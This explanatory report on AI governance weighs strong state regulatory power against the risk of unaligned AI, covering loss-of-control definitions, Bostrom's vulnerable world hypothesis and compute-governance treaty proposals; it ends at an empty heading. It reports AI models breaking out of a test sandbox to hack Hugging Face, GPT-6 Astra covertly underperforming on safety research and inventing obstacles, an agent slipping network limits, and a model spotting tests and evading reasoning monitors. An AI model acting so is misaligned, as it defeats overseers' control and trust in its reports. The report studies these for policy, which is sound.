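# State Power and AI Safety: Weighing a Strong Regime Against the Risk of Unaligned AI

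## What are the two dangers being weighed?

A central dispute in AI governance is how much power states should have over AI development. Some researchers think that a sufficiently advanced AI system could escape human control and do irreparable damage, and that only governments with strong coercive powers can stop companies and rival states from building one. Their critics answer that a government or alliance powerful enough to stop everyone everywhere could become oppressive, and might then be impossible to remove. Both sides fear an irreversible outcome, but they disagree about which is more likely and about how much state power it would take to prevent an AI disaster without causing lasting oppression.

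### Unaligned AI and loss of control

Unaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious or conscious. Developers train a modern model by repeatedly adjusting it towards outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed research review published in February 2026, describes two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is sound but the model learns the wrong lesson from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always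 sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The worry is that AI systems that can act on the world will make errors like that of the game agent that ran to the wrong corner, but with harmful results. One example came in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards and coordinated with one another without human direction, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Between July 11 and 13, they got into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private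 code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police without knowing whose models were responsible.

Headlines called the agent "rogue", but Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) because the agent had cheated to complete a task it was assigned. A system can still be unaligned without being hostile, if it pursues a goal by means that the people who set the goal would have forbidden. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists misalignment in training and evaluation as part of the explanation, along with reward hacking, which means scoring well through a loophole instead of doing the task.

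Whether the incident was also a loss of control depends on how the term is defined. In this report, it means a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace powerful AI systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar definition, in which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a much broader one, defining control as the ability to set goals and attain them. Under that definition, people can lose control by degrees, to systems far less capable than any superintelligence, and have long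 been exposed to such losses.

Booth's sources called the July incident the first real-world loss of control. OpenAI noticed nothing for more than a week after the intrusion began, so the incident qualifies by the looser measures. It doesn't meet the strict measure, because OpenAI then found the activity, disclosed it and began tightening its test environments. Only a loss of control in the strict sense belongs in a comparison with permanent tyranny, because people can end and learn from the other kind, even when it is serious.

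The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for the strict kind of loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them somewhere that gives them the access to do so. (People could also lose control more slowly, by handing over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, but that is a separate matter.) In February 2026, the report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the capabilities but fell well short, since they lost track of long tasks and their attempts to evade oversight tended to fail in basic ways. Part of that assessment is already out of date, because the July agents worked together over several days against real defences. However, they did not keep running against the will of owners who had decided to stop them, and the whole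 fear depends on that ability.

Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some find human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The incident bears mostly on this last view, because monitoring did catch the behaviour, but only six days after the break-in had ended.

### Why a tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe

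An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The philosopher Toby Ord, who did much to shape the present form of the idea, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis, *Are existential risks just about humanity*). In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord sorts such catastrophes by the kind of future that gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot leave, which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia.

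On Ord's view, the worst things about extinction are the deaths of the people then alive and the loss of everything that later generations might have done and enjoyed. A tyranny that nobody could ever end would destroy much the same future, though it would leave people alive to suffer under it. Anyone who ranks extinction among the worst possible outcomes because of that lost future has to rank an inescapable tyranny near it.

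Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by who wants them. People may drift into a miserable world that none of them chose, or most of them may want a world that is in fact nearly worthless. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest. Critics who warn about strong states have this third kind in mind. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes Ord's case at length. Ord takes the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as proof that a state can grow into an imperial superpower and still keep extreme control over its citizens. He doubts that either man had the means to make such rule last, and it is unclear to him whether either aimed to rule the whole world. He thinks AI that automatically monitors public places and the internet could make such rule easier to maintain, while encrypted messages and the internet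 itself help rebels. He concludes only that there is a credible chance the balance will tip towards control.

Not every terrible regime qualifies. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its population, as 80,000 Hours recount in a later article. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than seventy. Ord calls a dystopia a "dark age" if it ends and leaves humanity's prospects intact, however many people it kills. A regime qualifies only if entering it closed off almost all chance of a good future. It need not last for millions of years or be strictly impossible to overthrow. A regime that held on until some outside disaster wiped out humanity would count.

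Lasting tyranny means an oppressive government, worldwide or nearly so, that nobody can remove for a very long time. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), places a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove in the same class as extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI. It defines a separate class, catastrophic risks, for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery.

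Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys rival definitions and asks whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. The choice matters a good deal for tyranny. Suppose a world government leaves its subjects a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever getting free. This would be a catastrophe in terms of expected value, nearly all of which has gone, but perhaps not in terms of potential, since a good future is arguably still possible.

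The two dangers also differ in finality, however they are defined. Extinction is certainly permanent. People living under a tyranny could not know that it would last forever, and 80,000 Hours expects that most long-lived totalitarian regimes would eventually end. Officials are nearly certain to abuse strong state powers, so a critic who considers tyranny as serious as extinction has to show how that abuse could become irreversible. People who fear unaligned AI have to show the same about its harms, since software is also nearly certain to misbehave and can usually be fixed.

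### Six levels of state involvement

"Pausing" or "regulating" AI can mean very different things. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought*. David Manheim, a participant, thought afterwards that many opponents had been attacking something supporters did not propose. The table places the proposals on a scale to distinguish them. In it, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next step.

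| Level | What the state may forbid | What the state must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure and liability | Concealing serious incidents or test results. No model is off limits, but developers pay for the harm they cause | What companies report, and the evidence that courts obtain after harm |
| 2. Licensing of frontier models | Training or releasing a frontier model without a permit | The model, its test results and its safety case, before release and perhaps before training |
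| 3. Monitoring of chips and data centres | Buying, selling or running large stocks of specialised chips outside a register | Where the chips are, who is using them, and roughly for what |
| 4. International moratorium backed by force | Training above a set level, by anyone in any country | Data centres and chip factories on other states' territory |
| 5. A single state-run or multinational project | All frontier development outside the project | Everything inside the project, and enough outside it to rule out a rival |
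| 6. Worldwide surveillance and policing | Any act, by any person, that could produce dangerous AI | What individuals do everywhere, including in private |

A strong regime means rules backed by licensing, monitoring and force, so it begins at level 2. Duties to disclose and to pay for harm are not enough to make a regime strong.

Most of these levels have advocates. *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*, by Henrys, reports that after the July incident Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, which is a level 1 measure. He also wanted mandatory independent safety testing, which is level 1 only if a bad result does not block the model. Level 2 has support inside the industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access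 to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took a similar position in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, though he would reserve blocking for extraordinary situations and shield the decision from political favouritism.

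The participants in West's debate mostly had levels 3 and 4 in mind. They broadly agreed that in a successful pause, governments would ban models above some amount of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI), monitor high-performance chips at home, and deny chips to countries that did not join. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on AI risk, had gone further and asked states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

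Level 5, a single project, differs from the lower levels because the state owns the technology, and whoever runs the state can use it. Up to level 4, the state polices a dangerous technology that others want to build, or stops it altogether. Quintin Pope argued in the same debate that concentration of power is the biggest threat from AI, because AI systems may be more loyal servants than people. He would support rules that help small developers catch up with large ones and oppose rules that concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer hands. Someone with that view might accept a good deal of chip monitoring and still reject a single project that needed less of it.

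An argument for one level does not justify the next, because each step up needs its own premise. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, so the case for licensing rests on the claim that some harms are too large or too final for compensation. Chip monitoring assumes that developers would otherwise build frontier models without a licence and that their use of compute would reveal them. A moratorium backed by force assumes that other states would not hold back voluntarily and that the threat of force would not start a worse war. A single project makes sense only if somebody ought to build the technology at all and one builder would be more careful than several. Level 6 depends on the claim that small groups or individuals could build something catastrophic with ordinary equipment. Objections to a higher level do not automatically apply to lower ones either. For example, the objection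 that worldwide surveillance would be intolerable does not justify letting a company hide a break-in.

The levels may be linked in practice. Alexander pointed out that training methods and chips keep improving, so one day a laptop may be enough to train a dangerous model. A government that had promised to prevent this would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought an indefinite pause would either collapse or need ever harsher international pressure to sustain it, but he was willing to consider licensing. Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship here, since the usual problem with treaties is that states do not sign them or that they do not work. These are predictions about how governments behave under strain, so they need evidence about governments, which the logic of the scale cannot provide.

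### A short chronology

- 2008: The economist Bryan Caplan published "The totalitarian threat" in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited. Caplan warned that fear of global dangers could itself push states into a union that ends in totalitarian rule.
- 2019: Bostrom published "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which he argued that some future technology might destroy civilisation unless states acquire much stronger powers of policing and global governance.
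- 2023: Thousands of people, many AI scientists among them, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that asked AI companies to pause for six months. West's debate followed later that year, and by Alexander's account the organisers could not find one person to defend the six-month pause as written.
- 2026: On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone. A Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, that this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut its models off. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Officials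 had feared misuse, including by foreign military intelligence, as The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) makes clear. The Hugging Face break-in came less than two weeks after the restrictions ended, and it was mainly the work of a research model that OpenAI had kept in-house, where an order against deployment would not have reached it.

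## Why might AI risk justify strong state power?

Supporters of a strong regime treat gaps like the one that the Hugging Face break-in exposed as a reason to give states more authority. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Unaligned AI could do harm that nobody could reverse.
2. The harm would fall on people who never agreed to run the risk.
3. Competition keeps developers from restraining themselves.
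4. Only states can bind every developer.
5. States may therefore use strong powers to prevent the harm.

The reason to act in advance, instead of relying on liability, is that the harm could be irreversible. AI development also puts people at risk without their consent, unlike mountaineering, where adults mostly risk their own lives. If competition works as the argument assumes, good intentions inside the companies won't be enough. Even so, strong state powers are justified only if they would work and would do less damage than they prevent. Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known general version of the argument, and he left open whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

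### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot undo an invention once it has been made.

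Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If Szilard had found that some glass, a metal object and a battery were enough, he would have had to reveal the secret to other physicists to persuade them to keep quiet. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the excluded students would have tried to guess why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have responded to the loss of a few cities by confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and executing people on the spot for possessing them.

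Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, meaning that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That is far worse than anything in modern history, but humanity could recover from it, so someone can accept the hypothesis without believing that any technology threatens an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose this threshold because people who distrust surveillance might still accept surveillance to prevent destruction on that scale.

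The world is now in a semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for small groups to commit illegal acts, even ones that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice.

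He sorts the possible vulnerabilities by how the devastation would come about.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it | Nuclear rivals who could each win safely by striking first |
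| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead because they misjudge it | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter |

Bostrom considers four ways to avoid the danger. He thinks halting all technological development would be unrealistic, and so harmful that he would count it as an existential catastrophe in itself. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but expects this mostly to delay the danger. He also expects little from changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from technologies that make destruction easy by only 5% or 10%, because some of them would need just one willing person.

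Bostrom argues that preventive policing and global governance, both far stronger than any that exist, would together protect against most vulnerabilities, and that nothing narrower gives general protection. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers check anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. This policing could stop individuals, but restraining states would take a global authority that could hold them to an agreement even when they had strong reasons to break it.

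He does not conclude that anyone should build them. He calls his argument a pro tanto reason to do so, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also warns that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to control every part of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, he adds, political progress might end for good. He calls a surveillance system held in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism". But he says little about how likely these dangers are, so people who cite the paper as a case for a global police state are wrongly treating one consideration as an overall conclusion.

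### Where unaligned AI fits

In a footnote, Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence in the same class as the nuclear first strike. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take bigger risks. In this scenario, ordinary ambition and fear of rivals are enough to cause a catastrophe that nobody wants.

The classification affects how much state power the argument can support. If only a handful of companies and states can build frontier models, the world needs reliable control over them but doesn't need to watch what everyone else does at home. Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic surveillance might even worsen rivalry between states, unless they also had a way to settle their disputes. On the six-level scale, an AI race supports the case for licensing, chip monitoring and perhaps an enforced moratorium,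 but not for worldwide surveillance of individuals. That would change if ordinary computers could train a dangerous model, because AI would then resemble the easy bomb.

AI could also be a hidden risk, one that developers fail to recognize before launching a system. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2. They assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed a great deal, and the yield was 15 megatons. Better coordination among AI developers would not stop them from launching a system they all wrongly believed to be safe. A single state-run project could make the same mistake, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice it. Hidden risk therefore supports independent scrutiny more than central control.

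The typology covers only human motives, but an AI system beyond human control would itself be an actor, with aims its makers never chose. A bomb, by contrast, does nothing until somebody uses it. Ending the race would remove the pressure to launch early, but somebody would still have to work out how to make the system safe.

### Evidence from late 2026

The evidence is limited to whether developers can tell when a model departs from their intentions and how much time they will have to fix it. No event in 2026 showed AI doing irreversible harm.

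In August, OpenAI's staff noticed that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, was doing poor work on safety research. It reported technical obstacles that did not exist and abandoned solutions that worked. One researcher who was using it to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then progressed quickly with a different model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that OpenAI used pairs of coding tasks to test whether Astra treated safety research differently. The code in each pair was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation made one task look like safety research and the other like work on AI capabilities. Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities work. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

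Most of the gap was covert, since it was still 4.7 points after OpenAI excluded open refusals and every run in which the model's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when the researchers also excluded every run with even a passing ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the written reasoning. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

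The blogger thezvi collected the reactions in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, thought that a surprise like this means developers do not know what is going on inside their models and should back off. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was merely uncomfortable with work such as training other models to break their rules. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help.

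Nanda is right that this counts as misalignment, whatever the motive. The finding also makes it less likely that monitoring will catch bad behaviour in time, because OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the sessions that first worried its researchers. But quietly doing less work on tasks a model treats as unethical is far less extreme than seizing power or resisting shutdown. If this fault led to catastrophe, it would most likely do so indirectly, by slowing safety research and causing researchers to wrongly conclude that a method has failed.

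Other tests gave mixed results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Mint also reports that on September 20 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In July, the company had taken more than a week to notice a problem.

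Containment is improving, but the models are getting harder to check. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports from OpenAI's documentation that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, gave more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good test results are weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (quoted in Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

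The second body of evidence concerns the speed of AI development. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research from the inside. In November, it estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as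 they would be without AI, but METR's criticism of such surveys is a good reason to discount that figure.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also found strong evidence, on three of four measures, of the acceleration in Anthropic's data. Epoch disagrees with Anthropic about the cause and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

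If the trend continues, developers will have less time to find faults like Astra's before the next model arrives. A naive extrapolation in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, perhaps less than a year away. The blogger thinks it will probably kill everyone if it comes that quickly. METR's measurements give some support to the timeline but none to the prediction that everyone will die, because they cover how capable the models are becoming and not what the models would do. METR also found that human researchers were still in control of the work. Outsiders can't check the whole analysis, because Anthropic redacted much of it. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish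 defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

### Who bears the risk, and who can limit it

Economists call harm that one party causes others without paying for it an externality, and the textbook remedy is a tax equal to the damage. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) suggests such a tax for harms that AI already causes, such as filling public debate with misinformation, and wonders about a broader "AI danger tax". He admits that future harms are harder to handle than present ones. Such a tax cannot work for extinction, because nobody could measure the damage and collect the tax afterward.

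Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, draws a stricter conclusion in a 2026 essay. If a private company is going to take a meaningful risk of killing everyone, he argues, it should have to produce a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. It should be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party has certified that the system meets clear standards. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report helps to explain the demand for a neutral party: even a company that publishes its reasoning can reason badly about its own product. (Whether the state must also get the consent of the people it protects is a separate question.)

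Competition does not always prevent restraint. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting one of them on August 28. In September it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than before at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, and less reliable in explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI took these steps while trying to win business customers from Anthropic.

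However, OpenAI both set the standard and judged when it had met it, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. None of these episodes tested whether a company would hold back for years while its rivals went ahead. Carlsmith points out that a leading developer can slow down only while its lead lasts, and that a developer that drops out leaves the danger with whoever stays in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic's own progress had sped up. Companies that would slow down together but keep going alone are doing what the competition premise predicts.

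A government can bind the companies on its own territory, and Carlsmith considers solving coordination problems like this one a main purpose of states. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though still fairly pessimistic. No equivalent authority exists over states, and he doubts that a world government would be desirable even if it reduced the risk from AI, because it would create a danger of its own. That leaves treaties, international inspectors and export controls. Pachocki has also called for international coordination, according to OpenAI's alignment blog. The premise that only states can bind every developer therefore holds only if states act together or one state can coerce the rest.

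### Carlsmith's argument from survival

Carlsmith challenges opponents of restraint who admit that, in some realistic futures, humanity survives only if it significantly restrains AI development. If they still reject restraint, he writes, then for those futures "our plan is to die". This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the danger but dismisses restraint as impractical. It doesn't settle how much restraint to adopt, because every policy would lead to disaster in some possible future. A critic of strong states could answer that, in other realistic futures, the restraint Carlsmith favors would lead to tyranny.

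He concedes much of this. He lists the concentration of power among his main worries about international restraint, and accepts that every available form of restraint could do more harm than good on balance, even while a significant risk from AI remained. He is most confident about "building the brakes", his term for giving humanity the option to slow down if stronger evidence arrives.

Delay also has a downside, even if the restraint works perfectly. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% chance per year of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from unaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or individual lives. He thinks this is easy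 to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades.

On this model, the case for delay depends on how fast the risk falls during that time. A very high risk does not justify waiting if nobody is making progress on safety, and a low risk may not justify any delay. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who would restrain AI over a risk of 1% or less, or who would keep a ban until someone formally proves that AI is safe.

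### Is the danger too speculative to justify coercion?

Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but does not think anyone can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology humanity might ever invent. Even if someone discovered a cheap method of mass destruction, that would not show that disaster had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are, and he complains that many technologists simply assume it. People's views on this depend heavily on their training. A physicist has seen simple rules produce enormous and unexpected effects, but an economist may not have that intuition.

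Nielsen imagines a planet to show how a black ball could stay hidden. It has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating, and fire is almost unknown there. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, and the sands burn across the planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example shows that a lack of evidence of danger doesn't guarantee safety. Before that discovery, however, the inhabitants had no more reason to fear fire than a thousand other imaginary dangers. Such possibilities can justify research and preparation, but they are a poor basis for ordering a particular company to stop. Nielsen would consider Bostrom's surveillance only if the hypothesis were very likely true and a catastrophic technology were close.

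Some objections to the hypothesis are weaker when applied to AI. One is that very few people want to destroy civilisation, and those who do may not be competent enough to manage it. That weakens the case for watching everybody, but companies racing to build AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. Another objection is that technological development need not continue, so governments could ban the most dangerous research instead of watching the whole population. For AI, that argument supports a moratorium, which is itself a strong regime.

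Other sceptics doubt the AI danger specifically. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and much less in their values. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with threats, as they have with earlier technologies, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and that an existential failure allows no second attempt.

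LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about whether AI failures will stay recoverable. The incidents of 2026 fit both views equally well. OpenAI discovered each one and tightened its controls, as LeCun would expect, but Yampolskiy would also expect a run of recoverable failures before an unrecoverable one. Past recoveries therefore do little to settle the disagreement, and waiting for decisive evidence could mean acting only after a catastrophe. Bostrom adds that treaties and monitoring systems take years to build, while a new danger might give only days of warning.

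That is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't justify every power a state might want. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a licensing system will have cost some money and caused some delay, and a legislature can repeal it. An attack on another country's data centre could start a war, which can't be undone. A contested forecast may be enough to justify licensing and building the means to halt development later. Using force against another state would need much stronger evidence that a failure could be irreversible, and nothing in 2026 has provided it.

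## What would an effective regime have to control?

A government that wants to be able to halt AI development has to know who is developing it. Officials might only need to count chips as they leave a few factories, or they might need to interview scientists and monitor their computers. The more officials have to monitor, the more harm they could do by abusing the system, so the danger of a strong regime depends heavily on which inputs it must control. Nearly every proposal starts with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and they are expensive, specialised and hard to make.

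### Two blueprints from 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published some of the strictest detailed plans. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the measures that a coordinated halt might need and grades how ready the technology is. Inspecting data centres gets the top grade, meaning there is no technical hurdle. Tracking the whereabouts and employers of key AI researchers, one of the most intrusive measures on the list, also gets the top grade. Chips that report their own location get the lowest grade, meaning there is no working prototype.

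A draft treaty followed later that year, from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training runs by their number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums a computer performs. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other AI chips, outside a monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

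That ceiling is low compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on anything like the same scale, possibly for decades.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out the other blueprint, a "Compute Pause Button" with an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. It combines three kinds of control. Technical controls are built into the hardware, such as a cap on total operations, a licence that a chip needs to keep running, or a limit on which other chips it can connect to. Traceability controls track chips and components through a global registry and require sellers to check who their customers are. Regulatory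 controls, such as export bans and production quotas, limit how many chips reach the market. The framework works a bit like income tax, where legislators define what people owe, employers withhold it and auditors check afterwards. Most of the mechanisms come from MIRI's earlier work, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some, especially the hardware changes, aren't ready.

They also expect better algorithms to make any fixed ceiling obsolete. A panel of experts would therefore revise it regularly, and could lower it when a model matched an older one's performance with less compute.

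The proposals differ widely on how much training compute is dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Only four name a limit, and their hard ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose the lowest ceiling because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model. The highest ceiling would probably not have stopped any model trained by early 2026.

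### What officials would watch, and who would notice

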